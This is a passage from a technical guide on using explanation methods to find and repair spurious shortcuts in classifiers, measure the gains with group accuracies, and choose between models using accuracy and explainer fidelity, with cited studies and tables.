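5. Compare the results with a clean model, which the developer trains on the same X-rays after removing the tags or making them equally common in both classes. It should have a low spurious score. Several training runs with different starting weights show how much the maps vary by chance.

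If the suspect model's maps mark the tag and the clean model's do not, the maps are evidence of the fault. If both sets of maps mark it equally, they are weak evidence about the fault, and the developer should rely on the spurious score. A high score justifies a repair even if the maps never marked the tag. A low score suggests that the model does not depend on this tag, but it may still rely on another signal that nobody has thought to test.

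## How to correct or tune a model and measure the gain

Once a developer has confirmed that a pneumonia classifier relies on a hospital's tag, they can remove the tag from the images, add X-rays that break the correlation between the tag and the disease, or penalise the network during training for responding to the tag. If the model works with named concepts, they can also remove the concept "tag". Most of these repairs involve retraining, which can make the model worse or give it a new fault, so the developer should decide beforehand how to measure the gain.

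### What to measure before and after

Ordinary held-out accuracy can fall after a successful repair. Suppose 1,000 held-out X-rays show 490 ill patients with a tag, 490 healthy patients without one, 10 ill patients without a tag and 10 healthy patients with one. A model that uses only the tag classifies 980 of them correctly, or 98%. A repaired model that ignores the tag and classifies 85% of the X-rays correctly from the lungs therefore appears 13 points worse.

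Scoring the four groups separately shows the gain. Average-group accuracy, the unweighted mean of the four scores, rises from (100 + 100 + 0 + 0)/4 = 50% to 85%. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four, rises from 0% to 85%. The developer needs to know which X-rays have tags to calculate either figure, but not to test the model on shifted data, such as X-rays from a hospital that uses no tags.

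The newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers shows the same pattern in real data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects. After the researchers removed many of the misleading words by hand and retrained it, its held-out accuracy fell to 88.6%, but its accuracy on the web pages rose to 69.0%.

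A before-and-after comparison cannot show that explanations produced the gain, because people may find the fault just by looking at the model's mistakes. A control group should therefore get the same examples, predictions, time and tools, but no explanations. If accuracy on shifted data rises from 57% to 70% with explanations and from 57% to 66% without them, the explanations account for 4 of the 13 points.

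Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, describe four set-ups for such tests:

- **Identify and trust:** people look for a known fault and decide whether to trust the model, while a control group sees only its predictions.
- **Model comparison:** people choose between a faulty model and a sound one with similar validation scores.
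- **Identify and improve:** people mark features to remove or correct the explanations, and the researchers compare test performance before and after retraining.
- **Data contamination:** people look for training examples that the researchers have tampered with. The researchers count how many they find and how much relabelling those examples improves the model.

Each set-up needs a model that has learned the planted fault, so researchers must check that first. Idahl and colleagues took a set of film reviews and removed every negative sentence containing the word "movie". A network trained on the rest correctly classified only 47.5% of the test sentences containing "movie", about the same as guessing, so it had learned to treat the word as a sign of praise. Fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained "movie".

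Because so few sentences were affected, a study that shows people only those sentences would overstate how much explanations help. Someone who reads ten randomly chosen sentences has less than a 29% chance of seeing the word "movie".

### Delete features and retrain

The simplest repair is to delete the misleading feature from the data and retrain the model. The idea of letting users make such corrections predates LIME. In 2015, Kulesza and colleagues described explanatory debugging, in which users see the reasons for a program's predictions and correct them. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approach helped laypeople quickly adapt spam filters to their needs.

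Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether online workers with no knowledge of machine learning could repair the newsgroup classifier. Each worker saw ten posts, each with a LIME explanation of ten words, and marked words to delete. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words. Ten workers in the first round produced ten classifiers. In the second round, five workers examined each of these, which gave 50 classifiers, and a third round gave 250.

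A round took an average of 3.6 minutes, so each final classifier needed just under 11 minutes of work over the three rounds. By then the workers had removed about 200 words. The researchers tested the classifiers on 819 web pages about each subject, and the workers did not know about these pages. Average accuracy improved, and the classifiers became more alike from round to round. The workers also largely agreed on what to delete. Of the 200 words, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them.

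The choice of posts affected the result. One group saw posts chosen by submodular pick, a method that selects posts whose explanations together cover as many important words as possible. Another group saw random posts, removed only 157 words and improved the classifier less.

The experiment had no control group that deleted words without seeing explanations. "Posting" and "Host" obviously have nothing to do with religion, so workers might also have deleted them from a plain list of the most common words in each class. The experiment shows that laypeople can repair a classifier with LIME, but not how much of the improvement came from LIME's explanations.

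Deletion can also remove a useful feature, and a model that depends on it may then perform worse. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that a network could predict the label from either set. Its test accuracy averaged 92%, but fell to 81% when the researchers removed the four flower measurements from the test data. The tumour measurements remained, but the network had not learned to rely on them alone.

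### Correct or add data

If the labels are wrong, the developer can use influence functions to find suspect examples and correct them. If the model relies on a spurious signal, the developer can add examples in which the signal doesn't match the label, such as tagged X-rays of healthy patients.

When such examples are rare, a generative model can produce them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which starts from counterfactuals, images altered just enough to change the model's prediction. Suppose a model switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" when the only visible change to a photograph is a darker watermark. A person checks the altered photograph and still labels it "not smiling", and the developer adds it to the training data with that label. If the mouth has instead changed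 into a smile, the model switched for a good reason, and the developer discards the image.

CFKD therefore adds examples where the model's prediction differs from the person's judgment. It can work even if the original data contain no counterexamples, but someone has to judge every altered image.

### Penalise attributions on forbidden features

Ross and colleagues leave the data unchanged and alter what the training procedure rewards. Their method needs a person to mark the features that should not matter in some of the training examples. Training then minimises this loss:

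L = Σ −log p(n) + λ1 × Σ (A(n,d) × G(n,d))² + λ2 × Σ θ²

Here n stands for a training example and d for one of its features. The three terms have different jobs:

- **Right answers:** p(n) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The term is zero when the model is certain and correct, and grows as that probability falls.
- **Right reasons:** A(n,d) is 1 if a person has marked the feature as irrelevant in that example, and 0 otherwise. G(n,d) is a gradient, the rate at which the log-probabilities of all the classes, added together, change with the feature. The term is therefore large when the model is sensitive to a forbidden feature.
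- **Regular:** θ stands for the model's parameters. Penalising their squares is a standard way to discourage extreme values.

For a simple two-class model that multiplies the tag by a weight w, the gradient is w × (1 − 2p), where p is the predicted probability of pneumonia. If w is 2 and the model correctly predicts pneumonia with a probability of 0.9, the gradient is −1.6 and its square is 2.56. The right-answers term is only −log 0.9, or about 0.105.

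Ross and colleagues advise setting λ1 so that the two terms are similar in size, which here means about 0.04. They used 1,000 in most of their own experiments. If λ1 is too small, the penalty can have little effect on the model, and if it is too large, the model may stop learning the task.

They shrank the gradients of irrelevant features rather than enlarging those of relevant ones, because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the input is far from the model's decision boundary. They penalized the use of irrelevant features instead of deleting them because people's marks can be imprecise. A box drawn around a tag might include part of a lung, and a penalty still lets the model use that part if it helps enough.

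One test of the method used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test, compared with 96% in a test on digits without squares. Penalising gradients on the squares corrected this.

A penalty can also lead a model to a different rule. In another experiment, a network could sort small coloured images into two classes equally well by their corners or by their top row. It always learned the corner rule until the researchers penalised it for using the corners. Marking the corners on only 50 images, about 0.2% of the data, was enough to change the rule if every training batch included some of those images.

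If nobody knows which features to forbid, the developer can train several models in turn, penalising each new one for using the features that earlier ones used most, and let an expert compare the results. With the coloured images, this procedure found both rules. The third model had no valid rule left to learn and did no better than guessing, so the researchers knew when to stop.

#### Supply the right reason instead

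Forbidding a model to use a wrong reason does not show it the right one. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, also argue that the two goals can conflict during training. One loss term may push a parameter up while the other pushes it down, so the network hardly learns.

The method alternates between two steps. In the first, the network learns from the labels as usual. In the second, it receives a copy of the image with everything blacked out except the region a person marked as the reason for the label. An extra layer inside the network learns to make the features of the full image resemble those of the marked region, while the rest of the network stays fixed.

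To check whether the networks had learned the intended reason, Tao and Shokri tested them on new pictures that follow the same rule. Networks trained to tell drawings of foxes with triangular heads from drawings of cats with round heads had to tell plain triangles from circles. This test needs no explainer, so a misleading attribution map cannot affect the result. The table shows the average accuracy of 30 networks.

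| Training images | Labels only | Ross's penalty | Supplied reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, equal classes | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 1,000, equal classes | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |
| 1,000, one class only 10% | 83.4% | 82.4% | 82.5% |

Supplied reasons helped most when there were few images and did not help on the large unbalanced set. The penalty, which also uses information beyond the labels, did hardly better than ordinary training. But most of these tests used simple drawings, and a region that fully explains the label is easier to mark on a drawing than on an X-ray.

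#### How reliable people's corrections are

Both methods depend on people marking the right region. Their marks could be biased if the order of the examples affects how much they trust the model. Pesenti and colleagues tested this with 713 people, who saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a model had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm or move each box. The model was fictitious, which let the researchers control when it made mistakes.

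In the first experiment, the model got better, got worse or stayed the same over 40 images. The participants' boxes covered 75% to 76% of the face on average in all three groups. In the second experiment, the participants believed an update had changed the model between two sessions, and the average in the second session was 78% for every group. The researchers found a few statistically significant order effects, but they were small and inconsistent.

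Image difficulty mattered far more. In the first experiment, boxes covered 88% of the face in easy images and 62% in difficult ones. Errors that large support using a penalty rather than deletion. The study did not retrain a model on the corrections, so we can't tell from it how much such errors would reduce the gain. Finding a tumour also takes expertise that finding a face does not.

### Remove a concept

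A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for concepts such as "beach" or "hooked beak", then combines the scores in a simple final layer to make its prediction. A person can therefore delete a concept directly, without a post-hoc explainer.

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to remove spurious concepts from models that distinguish water birds from land birds. In the training photographs, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. The researchers compared several ways of using this feedback on two types of model, PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

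| Repair | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Remove the concepts | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Remove them and retrain normally | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Remove them and retrain with new weights | 74.2% | 55.6% |
| CBDebug (new weights and altered images) | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Removal alone made Post-hoc CBM worse. It had only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 in PIP-Net. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that it had relied on the background instead of the useful concepts.

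Ordinary retraining helped Post-hoc CBM only a little, because correlated concepts replaced the deleted ones. Before the repair, its five most important concepts for water birds included backgrounds such as "beach" and "lake". After removal and retraining, "water" was among the top five for water birds, and "bamboo" had appeared in the top five for land birds. The photographs still linked background and label, so the model learned the same shortcut through other concepts.

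CBDebug, the researchers' own method, weakens that link. It scores every training photograph for the deleted concepts, then trains a small classifier to distinguish real pairs of scores and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If the classifier gives a photograph an 80% chance of being from the shuffled set, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. At 20%, its weight is 0.25. A water bird in front of bamboo is unusual in the real data, so it counts for more in retraining. CBDebug also adds deleted backgrounds to some low-weight photographs without changing their labels.

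Ordinary retraining is a good control in this experiment because it used the same feedback and data. But the size of the gain is uncertain. For Post-hoc CBM, the standard deviation across the six sessions was about 16 points, far more than the difference between CBDebug and new weights alone.

Enouen and Galhotra also used a language model to choose the concepts to delete. With those choices, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy on a set of celebrity faces from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much errors in the worst-off group matter to the people using the model.

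### How repairs compare when data are scarce

The April 2026 reproducibility study compared five repairs on nine versions of five image datasets. Eight of these versions had only 800 training images and 200 validation images, and each rare group had 8 images for training and 2 for validation. Every repair started from the same faulty network. The table shows each repair's test results, averaged over the nine versions.

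| Repair | What it does | Average-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with larger errors | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the signal from the network's internal state | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to the signal in the internal state | 78.9% | 60.5% |
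| CFKD | Adds counterfactuals with corrected labels | 84.1% | 63.4% |

The last three, which use explanation methods, did better on average than the other two. CFKD had the highest average-group accuracy in six of the nine cases. But on one version of a breast-cancer dataset, it left average-group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

The comparison also gave CFKD an advantage. Its guidance came from a second network, which replaced the human expert and was trained on balanced data that the other methods never saw. Deep feature reweighting works best with fresh data, but had to reuse images that the faulty network had already memorised. Sidney Bender, who co-wrote the study, also developed CFKD.

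The researchers had too few validation images to tell reliably which settings worked best. Each rare group had two, so a single image could change average-group accuracy by 12.5 points. For P-ClArC on one set of faces, a correction near the start of the network did better on the validation images, but one in the middle did better on the test images. A developer without a large balanced test set would not have discovered this difference.

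All the methods except CFKD also need labels showing which images contain the signal. SpRAy, which groups similar attribution maps, produced usable labels for only five of the nine versions. Only 20% of the images in one rare group it identified belonged there. On images of ovarian follicles, RR-ClArC reduced average-group accuracy from 72.5% to 68.8% when it used SpRAy's labels, but raised it to 79.8% when it used correct ones. An explanation that reveals a fault may therefore not be precise enough for repairing it.

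### When the explanation changes but the behaviour does not

A model can satisfy a penalty on its explanations and still have the fault the penalty was meant to correct. Suppose a tag's strength runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible), and a model's score for pneumonia is 0.1 when the strength is below 0.5 and 0.9 when it is above. Every training image has either no tag or a fully visible one. At both strengths, a slight change in the tag doesn't change the score, so the gradient and Ross's penalty are both zero. Yet pasting in a fully visible tag raises the score by 0.8. A gradient map would not highlight the tag, but the spurious score would remain high.

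Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested how far explanations and behaviour diverge in practice. Their networks had to recognise items of clothing pasted onto photographs. In the training data, a coloured patch, the type of background or a tint over the whole image often correlated with the correct answer. The researchers compared penalties on attributions outside the clothing with a simpler method that added copies of the images showing only the clothing to the training data.

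The researchers measured accuracy on images in which the signal was random, and plausibility as the share of the attribution that fell on the clothing. The attribution penalties raised plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in plausibility. It worked best for patches and backgrounds, which the researchers could cut away. A tint also covers the clothing, so cutting away the rest of the image does not remove it.

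These gains may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by its accuracy on the same random-signal images. Even at the most favourable strength, the attribution penalties produced only small gains.

Fidelity did not reliably increase when a network became more accurate or less dependent on the image background. Dembinsky and colleagues measured fidelity by removing pixels in order of importance and in reverse order, and comparing how soon the prediction changed. When backgrounds matched the label 95% of the time, training on the clothing alone made one network more accurate and less dependent on the background, but fidelity fell for all six explainers they tested.

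With the coloured patch, a combination of methods raised accuracy, plausibility and the network's reliance on the clothing, but fidelity fell again. The researchers think the explanations shifted towards the clothing more than the network's behaviour did. Before the repair, a map that marked the patch could be highly faithful because the network used the patch.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes language models trained to explain the behaviour of an earlier version of themselves. When the training also held their behaviour steady, their explanations matched the current model better than the earlier version. Otherwise, the explanations matched the earlier version better.

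*Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes a more favourable view of training with attributions. If penalising an attribution steers a model away from a known spurious signal, this is some evidence that the attribution reflects what the model uses. The paper adds that this evidence holds only if the developer has measured the change in behaviour directly, and that it does not replace a separate fidelity test.

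After tuning, the developer should therefore repeat the spurious-score test and measure fidelity again with a method that the training did not target. After training with a gradient penalty, a test that removes whole features is more informative than another gradient map. A different explainer can also help. In the clothing experiments, the gains in plausibility carried over to other gradient methods, but much less to LIME and SHAP. If the model's behaviour has improved but the explainer's fidelity has fallen, the developer can keep the new model but needs a better explainer to look for its remaining faults.

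## How to choose between models using accuracy and explanations

Many developers train several types of model, and repairing one adds another version to choose from. The usual rule is to pick the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data. This rule can fail when the held-out data have the same defect as the training data, and explanations may then help a person choose better.

### The newsgroup experiment

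Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with their newsgroup classifier and a cleaned version retrained without many of the misleading words. The original is more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%), so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would pick the wrong one. One cause is the header word "Posting", which appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are about atheism. The held-out posts have the same headers, but web pages don't.

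The researchers recruited online workers who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker saw six documents with the two classifiers' explanations side by side, and each explanation contained at most six words. The worker then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The researchers shuffled the documents and the positions of the classifiers so that workers could not infer the answer from the layout.

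The experiment had four versions, with 100 workers each. Two used LIME, and two used a greedy explainer, which removes the words that contribute most to a prediction until the prediction changes. For each explainer, one version showed random documents and the other showed documents chosen by submodular pick, the method that also chose posts in the retraining experiment.

Submodular pick first explains every document. It then scores each word's importance as the square root of the word's total absolute weight across all the explanations. It picks documents one at a time, choosing the one that adds the most importance from words not yet covered.

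Suppose there are three documents, A, B and C, and the total weights are 0.81 for "Posting", 0.49 for "Host" and 0.16 for "church". The importances are then 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The explanations of A and B both contain "Posting" and "Host", and C's contains only "church". The method picks A first, which covers a total importance of 1.6. B would now add nothing and C would add 0.4, so it picks C next. Two documents chosen at random would be A and B a third of the time, and the reader would then see the same two words twice.

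Workers were good at identifying the better classifier in all four versions. Submodular pick greatly improved their choices, and LIME led to better choices than the greedy explainer with both methods of picking documents.

Like the retraining experiment, this one had no control group that worked without explanations.

### The same choice with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues also replaced the workers with a program, which let them repeat the choice 800 times. They added ten artificial words to reviews of books and DVDs. In the training and validation data, each artificial word appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of the reviews in each class, so it no longer helped to predict the class.

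They then trained pairs of random forests, each made of 30 decision trees, until the two forests' accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% on the validation data and by at least 5% on the test data. With 320 validation reviews, one review changes accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points, so both forests must have classified the same number correctly. Validation accuracy therefore could not help in choosing between them.

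The program read a limited number of explanations and marked every artificial word it found as untrustworthy. It then counted the validation predictions that depended on marked words, according to the explainer, and chose the forest with fewer such predictions. The program chose the right forest more often with LIME than with the greedy explainer. LIME with submodular pick did best, and its advantage over random picking was largest when the program read only a few explanations.

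Another explainer, Parzen, led to choices only slightly better than guessing. It approximates the whole model and uses the gradient of that approximation as the explanation. In tests on simple models whose important words were known, Parzen found few of those words, while LIME did well. Parzen's low fidelity is a likely reason for the poor choices.

Raising fidelity further may not help. In *Contextual Local Explanation for Black Box Classifiers*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation with CLE, a version of LIME whose surrogate also gives weights to pairs of words, such as "not" and "bad". On book reviews, CLE's average error in imitating a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, was 0.006, compared with 0.026 for LIME. Yet the two explainers led to the right choice of forest about equally often. The artificial words acted individually, so weights for pairs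 could reveal little more about them.

The simulation also made one part of the task easier than it is for people, because the program already knew which words were artificial.

### When both models look reasonable

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) argue in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that people in such experiments can succeed by relying on what they already believe. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable it is rather than by its logic. In the newsgroup experiment, one classifier used words unrelated to religion, so people could reject it using common sense alone. The researchers wanted to know what happens when both models more or less match people's expectations.

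They used three models that answer a question by marking a phrase in a short Wikipedia passage:

- BERT-base, a language model trained for this task, was the best.
- TinyBERT, a smaller model distilled from BERT and trained for the same task, had an F1 score about 20 points lower.
- The last-word model was a BERT-base trained to mark the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appears.

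Forty-eight online workers saw explanations from two models side by side and chose the one they thought would perform better. The table shows the proportion of correct choices.

| Pair of models | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base and the last-word model | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| BERT-base and tinyBERT | 0.85 | 0.52 |

With integrated gradients, workers who compared BERT-base with tinyBERT did hardly better than guessing, despite the 20-point gap between the models. With plain gradients, workers chose correctly 85% of the time. The results for the easy pair did not predict this, because integrated gradients scored higher there, though not by a statistically significant margin.

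The workers also described how the worse model would fail. When they compared BERT-base with tinyBERT using integrated gradients, they complained in half of their answers that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with only about 15% when they used plain gradients. Integrated gradients did not necessarily have lower fidelity, since the models may have used words that seem irrelevant to people. González and colleagues suggest that engineers might make better use of the same explanations.

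An earlier experiment also found that people struggle to pick the better model when the worse one has no obvious fault. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, trained two networks to classify Amazon reviews. One had an F1 score of 0.90, and the other scored 0.81 because they stopped its training after one pass through the data. People saw a review that both networks had classified the same way, with up to three words or phrases highlighted for each network, and chose the more reasonable network.

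A confident correct choice scored 1, a confident wrong choice −1, and no preference 0. None of the seven explainers did significantly better than random highlights. The best explainer averaged 0.07, compared with 0.02 for random highlights.

Explanations helped a little more on scientific abstracts, where the worse network had learned from only one narrow topic in each field. LRP and DeepLIFT, two explainers that highlighted whole phrases, scored 0.24 and 0.22 when both networks were right, but no explainer was clearly better than the others when both were wrong. The task may also have been harder because each question showed only one text, while the newsgroup workers saw six before deciding.

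The look of the explanations also affected people's choices. If two explanations were about equally good, people preferred the one with more highlighted text. Some also penalised highlights that ran from one sentence into the next. A developer should therefore show explanations of the same length and form for every model.

### Why a fidelity score cannot rank models

A fidelity score depends on both the model and its explainer, and it does not measure how well the model performs its task. Having the highest fidelity score is therefore not enough reason to choose a model, even when people find the explanations hard to compare.

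If a model labels every X-ray normal, a surrogate that always outputs "normal" matches it perfectly, and an attribution that gives every pixel zero has an infidelity of 0, the best possible score. If 95% of the patients are healthy, the model is also 95% accurate, even though it detects no cases of pneumonia.

Other measures give different results for the same model. Deleting any part of the image leaves the model's output unchanged, so comprehensiveness is 0 for every rationale, which would normally suggest a poor explanation. R² is undefined because the output never varies. None of these results shows that the model is useless.

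The problem also affects models that work. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) compares two models that multiply four features by fixed weights and add the results. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one model, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other. For an input where every feature is 1, both models output 1, and each model's weights are a perfectly faithful attribution.

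Removing the features one at a time, from most to least important, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. (This version of AOPC leaves out the drop of zero before any feature is removed.) The second model gets the better score only because it relies mostly on one feature.

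Language models differ in the same way. For each model and each short Yelp review, Edin and colleagues tried every possible order of removal to find the highest and lowest AOPC. The highest possible score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best for the first model and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared such scores across models without accounting for these different ranges.

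Their correction rescales each score by the limits of its own model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Both linear models now score 1. Trying every order would take too long for longer texts, so the limits are estimated with a search that keeps only the most promising orders. In tests with 12 language models, the correction often changed the ranking of models but rarely changed the ranking of explainers for a single model. On longer Yelp reviews, the rank correlation between original and corrected sufficiency scores was 0.47 for models and 0.97 for explainers.

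Even a corrected score does not show which model is better. The best explainer had a corrected comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the explainers' simplifying assumptions fit the RoBERTa model less well. If so, the low score is a reason to look for a better explainer for that model rather than to reject it.

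### Fidelity as a threshold

A fidelity score can help a developer decide whether the models' explanations are worth comparing. The developer tests each model's explanations against random ones and sets a separate pass mark for each model. If both models pass, a strange explanation is more likely to reflect strange behavior in the model. If one fails, its explanations could look strange because of the explainer, so the developer should try another explainer or use a direct test such as the spurious score.

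The random-forest simulation is consistent with this use of fidelity. Parzen's explanations were too poor to guide the choice between models, but LIME's were good enough that CLE's extra precision made no clear difference.

Low explainer fidelity can rule out a model when its use requires faithful explanations. For example, a lender that must give accurate reasons for refusing credit cannot use a model that no explainer describes well enough, even if its predictions are highly accurate.

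A strict threshold can also reject useful evidence. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to check whether strings of brackets were properly nested. Every string in the training data was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on the kinds of string they had seen in training. They differed on strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order.

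Attention heads control which parts of the input a network draws on. In some of the networks' heads, attention on familiar strings tracked the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Networks with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings, so the pattern predicted their behavior.

The researchers then made every head attend equally to all the earlier brackets. If the heads helped to carry out the nesting rule, accuracy on the new strings should have fallen. In networks with one common type of head, it rose, so these heads had been interfering with the rule. The claim that they implement the rule would have failed a fidelity test, although their presence was a good sign that the network followed it. To discover this link, the researchers needed many networks whose behaviour on the new strings they had already measured. A developer choosing between two models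 seldom has so many.

The experiment is also a reason to test fidelity on more than held-out data. Making the attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones. The correlation between the effects on familiar and new strings was 0.24.

### Equally good models with different explanations

Sometimes several models from a Rashomon set pass the fidelity check, but their explanations differ. A model M belongs to the set if it meets this condition:

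L(M) ≤ L(M*) + ε

Here L(M) is the error of model M, M* is the best model, and ε is the difference in error the developer is willing to ignore. If the best model has an error rate of 10% and ε is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model with an error rate of up to 11%. The name comes from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how much such models' explanations differ. The study used five types of model, each trained on 24 tabular datasets with three random seeds, for a total of 360 trained models. Four of the types were built from decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forests), and the fifth was logistic regression.

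The study kept only the test inputs that all five model types put in the same class, on average 68.3%. It then ranked the features by their SHAP values and calculated the rank correlation for each pair of models, a total of 93,510 comparisons. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. It was below 0.5 in 35.4% of all comparisons.

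On an income dataset, XGBoost and logistic regression had at least one different feature in their top three for 199 of 200 people. XGBoost mostly ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression ranked education, sex and age highest. Someone checking for sex discrimination could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which model they examined.

Both explanations can be faithful, because the models agreed on each person's class but could still give different probabilities and respond differently to changes in the input. In logistic regression, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average, regardless of the other features' values. In a tree model, the effect of experience can depend on education, and SHAP divides this joint effect between the two features.

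A smaller comparison in the same study added neural networks. The table gives the average rank correlation and the share of comparisons below 0.5.

| Pair of models | Average correlation | Below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
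| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model drives the disagreement, but two neural networks disagreed almost as much as models of different types. The disagreement also depends on the explainer. With LIME on five of the datasets, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. The study also used different algorithms to compute SHAP values for trees and for logistic regression, which may explain part of the larger gap.

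Another experiment was meant to rule out randomness in training. On identical data, two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 for XGBoost and logistic regression. But by default, XGBoost uses every row and column for every tree, so the seed has almost no effect. The two models were probably identical, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of randomness.

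The study also proposes a reliability score, the average correlation between all pairs of near-equal models for one input. When four models scored above 0.7 on an input, a fifth agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when they scored below 0.5. A low score means that the choice of model changes the explanation for that input. Even when the score is high, the models may all rely on the same spurious signal.

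### Choosing an interpretable model instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should avoid this problem by using models that people can understand directly. She writes that explaining black box models is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm, and she describes possible uses of interpretable models in criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision.

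An interpretable model needs no separate fidelity test because the reader sees the model itself. If a short scoring rule gives points for a patient's ID number, the reader can see this in the rule but must still recognise it as a fault.

Ribeiro and colleagues had already argued for explainers that work on any model, because many of the most accurate classifiers are not interpretable and a shared explainer lets a developer compare different types of model in the same way. They also point out that a person cannot follow a prediction based on thousands of features, even if the model has a simple form and every weight is visible.

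The choice depends largely on how much less accurate the interpretable model is. Across Thackshanaramana's 24 datasets, average accuracy was 79.2% for logistic regression and 82.7% for XGBoost. Both used default settings, so tuning could change this difference, and an average is a poor guide to any one task. If an interpretable model falls within the Rashomon set for the developer's own task, choosing it avoids the fidelity problem with little loss of accuracy. If it performs much worse, the developer has to weigh its extra errors against the risk that an explainer might miss a fault in the more accurate model.

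### A selection procedure

When a developer compares several models, accuracy and explanations can each do part of the work.

1. Screen the models on task performance. Set a minimum that the task requires and remove the models below it. A narrow margin below the best score can be harmful if the data may be defective. Keeping only classifiers within 1 point of the best would have eliminated the cleaned newsgroup classifier.
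2. Check the fidelity of the explanations for each remaining model. Compare them with random explanations, and repeat the test with a second baseline value. If a model's explanations fail, do not use them as evidence for or against it.
3. Compare explanations of the same inputs. Submodular pick can find a varied set, to which the developer should add inputs where the models disagree and inputs with low reliability scores. Someone who knows the field should judge the explanations without seeing which model is more accurate. If a feature looks suspicious, test its effect directly.
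4. Confirm the choice with shifted data, such as X-rays from a different hospital. If the results contradict the judgment based on explanations, give more weight to the results, provided the new data resemble those the model will receive in use.

### When shifted data are enough

If a developer already has shifted data, even a few labelled examples can be a strong guide to which model to choose. *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (Singhal, Forristal and colleagues, 2022) tested how often ten examples identify the better of two language models, comparing accuracy on those examples with measures based on attributions. One test used pairs of sentences with swapped words, such as "a good person to become bad" and "a bad person to become good", which a model might wrongly treat as having the same meaning.

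For models that differed mainly in their training data, choosing by accuracy on ten such examples was correct 88.7% of the time, and choosing by average attribution on the swapped words was correct 91.4% of the time. On two other sets of misleading sentences, the figures were 90.6% and 81.6% for accuracy, and 91.3% and 87.1% for the best attribution measures. These measures worked because the researchers knew which mistake to look for. Some general-purpose measures did no better than guessing.

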